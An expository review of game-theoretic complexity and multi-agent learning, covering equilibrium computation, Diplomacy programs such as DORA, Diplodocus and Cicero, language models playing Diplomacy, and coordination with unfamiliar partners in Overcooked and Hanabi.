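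For cooperation, an arbitrary equilibrium is often not good enough. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total reward is NP-hard even with two players, as the following game shows. The game uses a social network and a number k of at least 2. Two players each name a person in the network. Both get 2 if they name the same person, 1 if they name two people who know each other, and 0 otherwise. Instead of naming anyone, a player may guess whom the other will name. A correct guess wins k + 1 from the other player. If the guess is wrong, or if both players guess, both get 0.

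If both players always named the same person, each would earn 2, but this is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to guessing and earn k + 1. The players have to spread their choices so that guessing gives no advantage. Suppose the network contains k people who all know one another, and both players name one of them at random. They name the same person with probability 1/k, so each averages 1 + 1/k. A guess would be right with probability 1/k and would average (k + 1)/k, which is the same amount, so neither player gains by switching. One can show that no equilibrium has a higher total, and that without such a group every equilibrium has a lower one. A fast method for finding the best equilibrium would therefore also determine whether such a group exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

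### Acting on a shared signal

Both problems become easy if the players can act on a shared signal. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution, then privately tells each player which action to take. No player gains by disobeying if the others obey. The two friends who disagree about Bach and Stravinsky could choose the concert by tossing a coin. They would always meet, and neither would do better than the other on average.

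To see why this is easier to compute, write p(BS) for the probability that the mediator sends the first friend, who prefers Bach, to Bach and the second to Stravinsky, and similarly for the other three combinations. When the first friend is told "Bach", obeying is at least as good as disobeying if

3p(BB) ≥ 2p(BS).

Three similar conditions cover the other pieces of advice. All four conditions are linear in the unknown probabilities, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium, and can find the one with the highest total reward just as quickly. In a Nash equilibrium, the friends randomise separately, so p(BS) has to equal one friend's probability of choosing Bach times the other's probability of choosing Stravinsky. A linear program cannot handle such products of unknowns.

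Learning programs can get close to this without a mediator. If every player keeps its regret low, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by ignoring the advice and always taking one fixed action. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average strategy then approaches a minimax strategy, which is why regret minimisation suited poker. The method can be used in other games, but with a weaker guarantee. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often claim this kind of learning reaches full correlated equilibria, when it need not. To reproduce the learned behaviour later, players may need a common source of random numbers.

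In games with several moves, the mediator recommends a complete plan, and the number of plans can be exponential in the size of the game. The difficulty of finding this kind of correlated equilibrium was an open question for almost twenty years. In November 2026, Cheval, Horn and colleagues proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. They used GPT-6.2 Astra to explore and derive their results. Earlier that year, however, the same group had proved that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether any such equilibrium has a total reward above a given threshold, and Horn then strengthened this to EXP-hard.

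### A dummy player, and teams

Adding a third player can make any two-player game zero-sum. A and B play the original game, while the new player, C, has only one action and receives minus the sum of their rewards. In the Stag Hunt, for example, C loses 8 when both hunters go for the stag. A and B have the same incentives as before, so the equilibria are also the same.

A method that could solve every three-player zero-sum game could also solve every two-player game, including the cooperative ones. Garrido-Merchán accordingly lists the three-player zero-sum problem as PPAD-complete, so a zero-sum game with more than two players is not guaranteed to be easy to solve.

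Some contests with more than two players can also be solved efficiently. Suppose each player plays separate two-player games against one or more opponents, uses the same action in each, and receives the sum of the rewards. If all players' rewards add up to zero, an equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time for any number of players, and learning with low regret leads to one. Dafoe and colleagues allow a similar exception for contests that split into separate pairs.

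Teams do not fit this pattern, because teammates have a common interest. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (June 2026), Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues settled how hard it is to solve a game between two teams whose members choose their actions independently.

| Team sizes | Finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One against one | in P |
| Several against one | CLS-complete |
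| Two against two, or more | PPAD-complete |

CLS, a class inside PPAD, covers problems that a program can solve through a series of small improvements, though it may need a great many. Games with two players on each side are as hard to solve as games in general, even though there are only two opposing interests and a small error is allowed. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that this difficulty explains why some natural learning methods fail to converge in two-against-two games.

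If the members of each team shared a coin flip hidden from their opponents, each team could randomise like a single player, and the linear program would work again. Dota 2 teammates can do this, but bridge partners cannot, because the rules restrict what they may tell each other.

### Players who see different things

Planning for a common goal is easy when one controller sees everything and chooses every player's actions. In a single round, the controller only has to find the largest number in the reward table. Over many rounds, the task becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker in a changing environment, which can still be solved in polynomial time. But the table can be very large. If each player has five actions, ten players have 9,765,625 combinations of actions, and twenty have about 95 trillion.

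Games are harder to solve when no player sees everything, and harder still when different players see different parts. The table is for games with fewer rounds than possible situations.

| Who decides | What they see | Complexity of planning |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | everything | P-complete |
| One controller | part of the situation | PSPACE-complete |
| Several players with one shared reward | different parts | NEXP-complete |
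| Two competing teams | different parts | NEXP^NP-complete |

Bernstein and colleagues proved the result for shared rewards by translating a tiling puzzle into a cooperative task. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can cover a huge square grid so that all neighbouring tiles fit together. In the cooperative task, each of two players learns one position on the grid and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. The tiles have to match if the positions are the same, and fit together if the positions are next to each other. The players are penalised if they break either rule.

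A single controller who saw both positions would only need to pick two suitable tiles, but two separate players can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they agreed beforehand on a correct way to tile the whole grid. A number with few digits can specify a very large grid, so their plan may have to be exponentially longer than the description of the task. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time method exists for such tasks, even if P equals NP.

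Competition seems to make games harder to solve. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* considers the problem of deciding whether one team has a plan that brings all its members a positive reward whatever the other team does. With at least two players per team, this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a NEXP procedure could solve if it could also get the answer to any NP question in one step. Theorists believe that this class is larger than NEXP but have not proved it. Allen's *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* arrives at the same class for teams of any size under one definition of rational competition.

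The difficulty of planning also depends on what players remember. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that if players react only to their latest observation, planning for a shared goal is NP-complete, as it is for a single memoryless player with a partial view. Planning for several players becomes harder than planning for one when each player acts on its own history, which the others have not seen.

If the players could share every observation without penalty, one of them could do all the planning, and the problem would reduce to the one-controller case. More limited communication may not make the problem easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied. They also identified useful cooperative problems solvable in polynomial time. Cooperative problems therefore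 range from reading off the largest number in a table to tasks that provably have no efficient solution.

### From worst cases to language models

These classifications do not predict which games a language model will play well. Hardness results describe the worst cases as games grow larger, whereas many tests of language models use two players and a handful of actions. A laptop can find every equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma almost instantly, so computational hardness does not explain why a model plays it badly.

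Large cases can also be manageable. Fortnow (2025) observes in *AI and Intro Theory* that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites a 2025 method that finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time on average for random games in which every reward is 0 or 1. The games people care about are not random, though they are also not designed to be hard to solve.

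A game can be in P and still be too large to solve in practice. A two-player zero-sum game with alternating moves can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its tree of possible moves, but the tree for chess is far too large to write down. AlphaZero's success at chess shows how well learning and search can approximate good play in that game, but the success may not carry over to another game, whatever its complexity class.

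Failures to coordinate may have nothing to do with computing power. The equilibria of the two-button game are easy to list, but the list does not help separately trained players match. According to Garrido-Merchán, treating a common-interest game as a problem for one controller preserves the best possible score but loses the information about which of several best combinations each player will pick. More computation cannot restore that information, so the players must rely on something they already share.

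Language models may already share a common language and many habits of ordering, naming, dividing and taking turns, because they learn from human text. These habits could help them coordinate, just as a common bias helps strangers match in the two-button game.

Shared human text is a reason to expect fewer mismatches, but it doesn't guarantee fewer. Human text contains conflicting conventions, such as driving on the right in America and on the left in India, and it offers little guidance for tasks that people have never done. Further training by self-play could also replace a common habit with one that only the training partners share. Experiments with unfamiliar partners are needed to measure how much the shared text helps.

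### What transformers can compute

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers as Game Players*, asked whether transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can carry out the methods that solve games. In their setting, a transformer trains on records of an existing learning algorithm playing many two-player zero-sum games. It then plays a new game with its weights fixed, adapting only by reading the record of play so far.

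Shi and colleagues prove that, for each of two algorithms, some set of weights lets the network carry it out. The first algorithm is V-learning, in which each player sees only its own actions and rewards. The proof for V-learning assumes that the network can divide numbers exactly, though division can be approximated to any desired precision. The second is VI-ULCB, in which one model moves for both sides. The original VI-ULCB repeatedly has to find a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, so Shi and colleagues replaced this step with a search for an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which takes much less computation.

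They also prove a limit on how far, on average, the trained transformer's strategies are from a Nash equilibrium. The limit is the sum of two terms. One shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds in the new game, and the other with the square root of the number of training games. In small experiments with games of one or two moves, transformers trained on 20 games did better than those trained on 10. Over time they approached equilibrium about as well as the algorithms they had imitated.

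The theorems show that the architecture itself is not an obstacle in two-player zero-sum games, although the constructed networks need more layers for longer play. They do not show that a model trained on ordinary text will learn such an algorithm, but researchers have measured the regret of language models directly. The theorems also do not cover cooperative or mixed-motive games, though Shi and colleagues expect that the approach could extend to more general games.

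For cooperation with divided information, the closest formal work is Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. They split a long input among several transformers that share a goal and can send messages. A single agent could always do the same job with about the same total amount of computation, so a team can save time but not work. What it can save depends on the task:

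- To look up one fact, the agent that holds it reports it. The number of messages stays constant however long the input is.
- To decide whether a long string contains an even number of ones, each agent handles a piece and the agents combine their answers. More agents finish sooner, but the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents.
- To answer "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", the agents first have to find the friend and then that person's boss. If the facts lie with different agents, every link in the chain needs another exchange, and adding agents does not make the chain any faster to follow.

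Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these predictions with Llama models that followed fixed protocols. On the strings of ones and zeros, the protocol from the theory did better than a majority vote among agents, especially when the strings were long. It was generally better on chains of facts too, although majority voting sometimes did better on the shortest chains, which had four links.

The protocols specified what each agent should send and when, whereas the programming agents that Khatua and colleagues tested had to work this out for themselves. The theory gives the least communication that a perfectly organised team needs, so it does not cover failures of organisation like those agents' failures.

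## Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy allows a fairly direct test of how well self-play carries over from two-player games to games with more players. Researchers at Facebook AI Research trained the same kind of program on a two-player version and on the usual seven-player version, which have the same map and almost the same rules. The program beat top human players at the two-player game, but in the seven-player game it did badly with every strong agent except copies of itself.

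### The game

Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe with 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres. Each of the seven players starts with three or four armies and fleets, and a player wins by controlling 18 centres. Each turn, all players write orders for their own units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring location, carry an army across water, or support another unit. An attack usually needs support to succeed, and the supporting unit may belong to another player. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but their promises are not binding. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves.

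Many games end in a draw. A common scoring rule then squares each player's number of centres and divides by the sum of the squares, so three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres score 59, 33 and 8 per cent. The scores always add up to 100 per cent, so subtracting an even share of 14.3 per cent from each of the seven players' scores makes Diplomacy a zero-sum game. Even so, a player who never cooperates has little chance of winning.

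The two-player version, France against Austria, leaves out the other five countries and any reason to cooperate.

### How DORA learns

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, wanted a program that could learn the game without human examples. The main obstacle is the number of choices. An action in Diplomacy is a complete set of orders, one for each unit, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ of them. No computer can solve a reward table of that size. The program, DORA, therefore solves a small table on each turn and keeps improving the choice of actions that go into it:

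1. A proposal network suggests 250 actions for each player, and DORA keeps the 50 that the network rates most likely.
2. A value network estimates how good the position after each combination of actions would be for each player.
3. DORA plays this small game against itself many times, shifting towards actions it regrets not having taken, until it has an approximate Nash equilibrium.
4. DORA then looks for good actions that are missing from the table. It takes likely actions from the equilibrium, changes the orders of units around one random location, and tests about a thousand such variants. If one of them does clearly better against the opponent's current strategy, DORA adds it and solves the table again.
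5. DORA plays an action drawn from the equilibrium, with some random exploration. It trains the value network towards the equilibrium's value and the proposal network towards its probabilities.

A game against a human player showed why the fourth step matters. An earlier version of the program, playing France, had an army next to several Austrian centres and rated its position as strong. Austria had more than four million legal actions, and only two of them could dislodge the army. The program had considered neither, but people quickly saw both. Searching near good actions made the trained program clearly stronger, while searching randomly among all legal actions helped much less.

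Bakhtin and colleagues prove that a simplified form of this procedure converges to the value of an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The simplified form stores a value for every position and considers every legal action. They have no such proof for seven players.

### Two players

Five leading players of the France–Austria game, including the one ranked first on a popular Diplomacy website, played 26 games against DORA. They could practise against it as often as they liked beforehand. DORA's average score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. Good play in Diplomacy involves randomising, so DORA sometimes draws the best action against the opponent's move by luck. The correction subtracts the difference between the value of the action DORA drew and the average value of those it might have drawn. As France, the harder side, DORA still scored 66 per cent, with a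 standard error of 7 points.

Bakhtin and colleagues then held DORA fixed and trained a copy of it only to beat the original. This opponent won 90.5 per cent of games, or 85.8 per cent when DORA also searched for new actions during play. No opponent could average more than 50 per cent over the two sides against a minimax strategy, so DORA was very exploitable even though it was better than the best people. The researchers did not find this surprising, since an opponent that faces one fixed program does not need to be unpredictable.

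Superhuman Go programs are exploitable too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a program in the style of AlphaZero, with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences, including extra training on ring positions and a different type of neural network, but newly trained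 adversaries defeated each one. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against its own style may never explore the positions it misjudges. In large games, self-play can evidently produce a program far stronger than any person without getting close to a minimax strategy.

### Seven players

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues again trained DORA from scratch, and they tested agents by seating one among six copies of another. SearchBot, the main comparison, learned from human games and also searches one turn ahead. The table includes a version of DORA that started with networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to propose actions during training.

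| One agent | Among six copies of | Score of the one agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1 |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5 |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2 |
| DORA with a human start | SearchBot | 36.3 |
| DORA with a human start | DORA | 3.2 |
| DORA | DORA with a human start | 2.2 |

In these pairings, the agent in the minority lost whichever agent it was. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent, but it should have scored well above 14.3 per cent if DORA were simply weaker. The two DORA runs also each did badly among copies of the other, and a difference in strength cannot explain both results.

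Incompatible conventions would produce this pattern. Suppose two neighbours want to attack a third player together. They have to agree on which region to attack, which of them will move, and which will support that move. Several arrangements may work equally well, as in the two-button game, but a support order for the wrong move achieves nothing. Six copies of one program share conventions that the newcomer lacks. DORA did not face this problem in the two-player game between Austria and France, because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games.

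Another possible explanation is that DORA's networks were trained only on positions that arise when DORA plays itself. Six unfamiliar players create unfamiliar positions, and the value network may misjudge them, much as KataGo misjudges rings of stones in Go. The minority agent would then lose even if the game required no coordination. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish this from a clash of conventions, but counting how often DORA's support orders matched its neighbours' moves would help.

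Part of the shortfall against SearchBot was also due to lack of skill. A version trained without the search for new actions scored 3.5 per cent among six SearchBots, and a little more training with the search raised this to 8.0 per cent, so DORA might have gone on improving. But the score of the version that started from human play fell from 36.3 to 28.4 per cent among SearchBots as self-play continued. More training usually makes a program stronger, so self-play was evidently making this version less suited to playing with players that had learned from people.

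### Six-player poker

Self-play without human data succeeded at six-player poker, so the number of players cannot be the whole problem. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which starts by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions, works out what the other available actions would have earned, and makes those that would have earned more likelier in future hands. This training took eight days on a single server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. In real games, Pluribus refines the resulting strategy by searching ahead.

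Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against five professionals at a time. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. That is a high rate for this form of poker, though the margin of error is wide. In a separate test, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and also won.

This result did not follow from any theorem. With six players, the same kind of self-play is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium strategy might not be safe, as in the three-player button game. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for the practical goal of beating professionals.

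The team behind a later Diplomacy program suggested that poker may have been a favourable case because it gives players few opportunities to cooperate. A poker player cannot strengthen another player's hand the way a Diplomacy player can support another's army. Many hands also come down to two players after the rest have folded, and mismatched conventions can then do little harm. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who was not involved, says in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that it had not been clear that the methods used in two-player poker would be enough to reach the highest professional level.

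Pluribus may still be exploitable. Brown and Sandholm note that it won fairly steadily over the 12 days of play, which suggests that the professionals found no weakness. But 12 days of human play is weak evidence that it has none, since Go players had used KataGo since 2019 without anyone publicly exploiting the weaknesses that trained adversaries revealed in 2022.

### Charging a program for unusual play

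If self-play leads away from human conventions, a designer can make departures from human play costly. Bakhtin and colleagues did this in 2022 with Diplodocus, which learns in nearly the same way as DORA. They first trained a network to imitate human games. Write τ(a) for the probability it gives to action a, and π(a) for the probability under the program's own strategy. During self-play, each player maximises

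average reward − λ × D, where D is the sum over all actions of π(a) × ln(π(a)/τ(a)).

D, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the program plays exactly like the imitation. It grows as the program favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of D.

Suppose that, in some position, people support a neighbour 90 per cent of the time and attack it the other 10 per cent. Supporting leads to an average final score of 0.20, and attacking leads to 0.25.

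| Strategy | Reward | D | Reward − λD with λ = 0.1 | Reward − λD with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always support | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.189 | 0.199 |
| Always attack | 0.25 | 2.303 | 0.020 | 0.227 |

With λ = 0.1, supporting is much better than attacking, and with λ = 0.01, attacking is better. A mixture does better than either action alone. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best mixture gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(reward of a / λ). The program then attacks about 15 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1 and 94 per cent of the time with λ = 0.01.

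If two actions earn the same reward, under this formula the program chooses between them in the same proportions as people do, however small λ is. A light penalty can therefore preserve arbitrary human conventions while letting the program depart from human play when doing so earns more reward.

During planning, Diplodocus draws a separate λ at random for each player, so that some simulated players closely imitate people and others mostly pursue reward. It then chooses its own move with a low λ, usually 0.0001, so it plays close to the best reply to fairly human behaviour from the others.

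Bakhtin and colleagues tested the result in a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus, one trained with a higher range of λ and the other with a lower range. A third, BRBot, was trained to maximize its score against imitations of people.

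| Program | Average score (%), with standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27 ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26 ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23 ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13 ± 3 | 32 |

The ranking includes only participants who played at least five games, and it adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the countries they played. The person ranked second averaged 25 per cent over 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues say that, with errors this large, the tournament does not show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. It also does not clearly show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot, but a larger test among programs did, with Diplodocus scoring 28 and 29 per cent and BRBot 18 per cent.

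The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, human games can teach a program sound tactics as well as conventions. Three experts reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which program had played them. One thought that DORA misjudged what people were likely to do, which fits the explanation based on conventions. Another complained that DORA made easily avoidable blunders even when working alone, which conventions do not explain. The human data probably helped Diplodocus avoid both faults, but we cannot tell from the tournament how much each improvement contributed to the gap.

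Later in 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) extended the approach to the full game with negotiation. Its program, Cicero, combined a planner similar to Diplodocus with a language model trained on messages from some 40,000 human games. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, then chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to. The language model wrote messages to fit those moves, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or gave away too much. Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose members did not know they were facing a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. The score does not measure how much the messages contributed. *Democratizing Diplomacy*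 (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues attributed Cicero's success mainly to its strategy.

### Language models without a planner

General-purpose language models can now play the full game without a separate planner or special training. Duffy and colleagues gave each model a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid.

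The stronger player, o3, had a smaller lead over Kimi-K2 when players could negotiate. Without messages, o3 finished 3.1 points ahead on a scale where each supply centre is worth one point. With messages, it finished 0.65 points ahead, a lead that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

Some of the models' apparent weakness came from their prompts. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the basic prompt and 9 of 10 with one that urged it to attack. These results show that the models can use the rules and negotiate in a shared language, but they are weak evidence about cooperation with strangers, because the opponents were always copies of the same small model.

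Other researchers have trained language models on the game itself. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned towards an equilibrium strategy and tested in games against six copies of DipNet, an older program that imitates people. Fine-tuning helped little when the model had to choose all its orders at once, because there were too many combinations, but it helped much more when the model split the decision into smaller parts. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models by reinforcement learning on full seven-player games with negotiation. The model plays groups of games from identical starting conditions, and training favours behaviour that earned more reward than the rest of its group. This reward measures success with the players present in training, so a model could still learn habits that fail with other players,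 as DORA did.

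## Overcooked and Hanabi with unfamiliar partners

DORA may have failed among strangers in Diplomacy because its conventions clashed with theirs or because it reached positions that its training had never covered. Differences in skill made the cause harder to identify. Common-interest games allow a cleaner test because nobody gains from a partner's failure. Researchers have run most of these tests in the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi.

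### Cooking with copies and with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or use whatever is in front of it. The game has five kitchens, including Cramped Room, where the cooks mainly have to avoid bumping into each other; Coordination Ring, where they have to get past each other on a narrow loop; and Forced Coordination, where neither can serve a soup alone.

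Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to do worse with people in cooperative games than in competitive ones, and they gave a small example. In a zero-sum game, a program might choose a move that gets it 3 against the best reply. If a person replies badly, the program gets 7, so the mistake helps it. In a common-interest game, the program might choose a move that gets both players 8 if the person makes the best reply, but only 1 if the person does something else.

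To test this, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split the records in half, and trained a network on each half to imitate human play. One network served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a person in the tests. Programs trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even a program that only imitated people. A program trained with the first network did much better with the stand-in.

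The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of program. The program trained with an imitation beat the self-play program in three kitchens and roughly matched the best program trained without human data in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suspect the advantage shrank because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play program always carried soup along the same route, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to move aside. The stand-in could not learn, so tests with it probably exaggerated how badly self-play does with people.

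### Unfamiliar situations

Some of the failures seemed to come from partners following different conventions. In one kitchen, the self-play program used only the top pot and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one. But an imitation of a person also behaves more erratically than a trained program, so training with one exposes a program to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this wider exposure was unlikely to explain their results, but they could not rule it out.

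In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation directly. They trained ten programs separately by self-play. At intervals, they had all the programs play one another, saved every tenth situation that arose, and started later training games from these saved situations. Each program still trained only with a copy of itself. The table gives average scores.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with copy | with other runs | Self-play from saved situations: with copy | with other runs |
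|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had no gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. In Forced Coordination, training on the saved situations closed almost all of the gap, so the programs had mostly been failing because they met unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. Their evidence is weaker for Coordination Ring, where 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. The programs were also not entirely unfamiliar with one another, because the saved situations came from games among the same ten programs and may have revealed some of their habits.

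Gessler and colleagues therefore redesigned the game to make coordination matter. In OvercookedV2, cooks see only part of the kitchen, and one may know which recipe to make when the other does not. Training from saved situations no longer helps much. In one kitchen where cooks lose points for mistakes, programs trained this way averaged 156 points with copies of themselves and −17 with programs from other training runs.

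### Hints that mean more than they say

Hanabi is a card game that depends on hidden information. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint to point out all the cards of one colour or number in another player's hand. Each card played correctly scores a point, up to 25, and the game ends early if the team plays three wrong cards.

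Hints are scarce, so good players read more into them than their literal content. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, found that teams combining programs from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero.

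### Working the lever game

Hu and colleagues designed other-play to prevent such private codes. In their lever game, where a match pays 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth, it works as follows:

1. The designer lists every relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Here, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine levers that pay 1. The 0.9 lever has to stay where it is, because it is different.
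2. In each training round, the program plays with a copy of itself for which the nine levers have been shuffled at random.
3. If the program chooses a lever that pays 1, its copy chooses the same one only one time in nine, so the average reward is 0.11. If both choose the odd lever, the reward is 0.9.

If the program chooses the odd lever with probability p, its average reward is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest when p is 1.

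The value of choosing the odd lever with a stranger depends on how the stranger chooses. Suppose the stranger picks the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. The odd lever then earns 0.9q on average and any other lever earns (1 − q)/9, so the odd lever is better if the stranger has even a slight tendency to pick it (q above 0.11). But ordinary self-play never settles on the odd lever, so choosing it earns nothing with a partner trained that way. Other-play is a good rule when designers can expect other designers to follow it too.

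In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable but the numbers are not, because cards must be played in numerical order. Other-play therefore shuffles the colours separately for each player, so that the players cannot develop conventions that rely on a particular colour, such as red. Hu and colleagues trained twelve programs with each of four methods. Two of the methods also trained each program to predict whether each card in its own hand was safe to play or discard.

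| Training | With copy | With other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with the prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores are almost identical when programs play with copies of themselves, but other-play helped a great deal with partners from other training runs. It still left some loopholes. One program used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works however the colours are shuffled.

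Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play program and one with a self-play program. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program, and lost all three lives in 45 and 85 per cent of games respectively. The self-play program had scored 20.99 with programs from other runs of its own training method, so a program can do well in cross-play and still be a bad partner for people.

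People also care about more than the score. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, paired people with a program that followed hand-written rules and with one trained by other-play. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) likewise reports that people regard rule-based programs as better teammates, although learned programs had come to perform slightly better. It gives 15 points as the best average any rule-based program had reached with people, while pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17.

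### Many partners, many kitchens

Other-play requires someone to list the game's symmetries, which may be hard outside card games. Training with varied partners avoids this. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple version in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained several programs separately by self-play and saved a copy of each early, midway and late in training. They then trained a new program with the frozen copies as partners. The early copies stand in for unskilled partners. The new program cannot rely on any single partner's conventions, so it has to respond to what its partner is doing.

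The population may still lack the habits of the partners the program will meet. Across the six kitchens of OvercookedV2, this method's average score with partners from other runs ranged from 1 to 46 points.

The 2025 paper *Cross-environment Cooperation* also varied the kitchens, training a program by self-play in a great many computer-generated layouts. A habit such as always using the top pot is of little use when the pots are in different places in each kitchen. The program worked better with unfamiliar people, although it had trained only with a copy of itself.

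Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a limit to this approach in an even simpler task, where two players must stand on the same one of two goals. Programs trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. Varying the positions does not help two strangers choose the same goal, just as practice does not help them choose the same button in the two-button game.

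Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both partners and kitchens. They trained partners by self-play across generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late copies of six of them, and then trained a new program with these copies, again across many kitchens. The new program also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, so it had to anticipate the partner's move to some extent. Earlier researchers had tried to vary both partners and kitchens without success. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, scores with unfamiliar programs clearly fell.

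The program adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, the top pot held two onions and the right pot held one. With a well-trained partner, the program added its onion to the right pot and left the partner to supply the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it walked to the top pot and completed that soup itself.

In November 2026, the researchers reported a test with 73 people. They assigned each person to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, to play one 200-step game with each of six programs in random order. The new program scored significantly higher than all five others, and people rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the others had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

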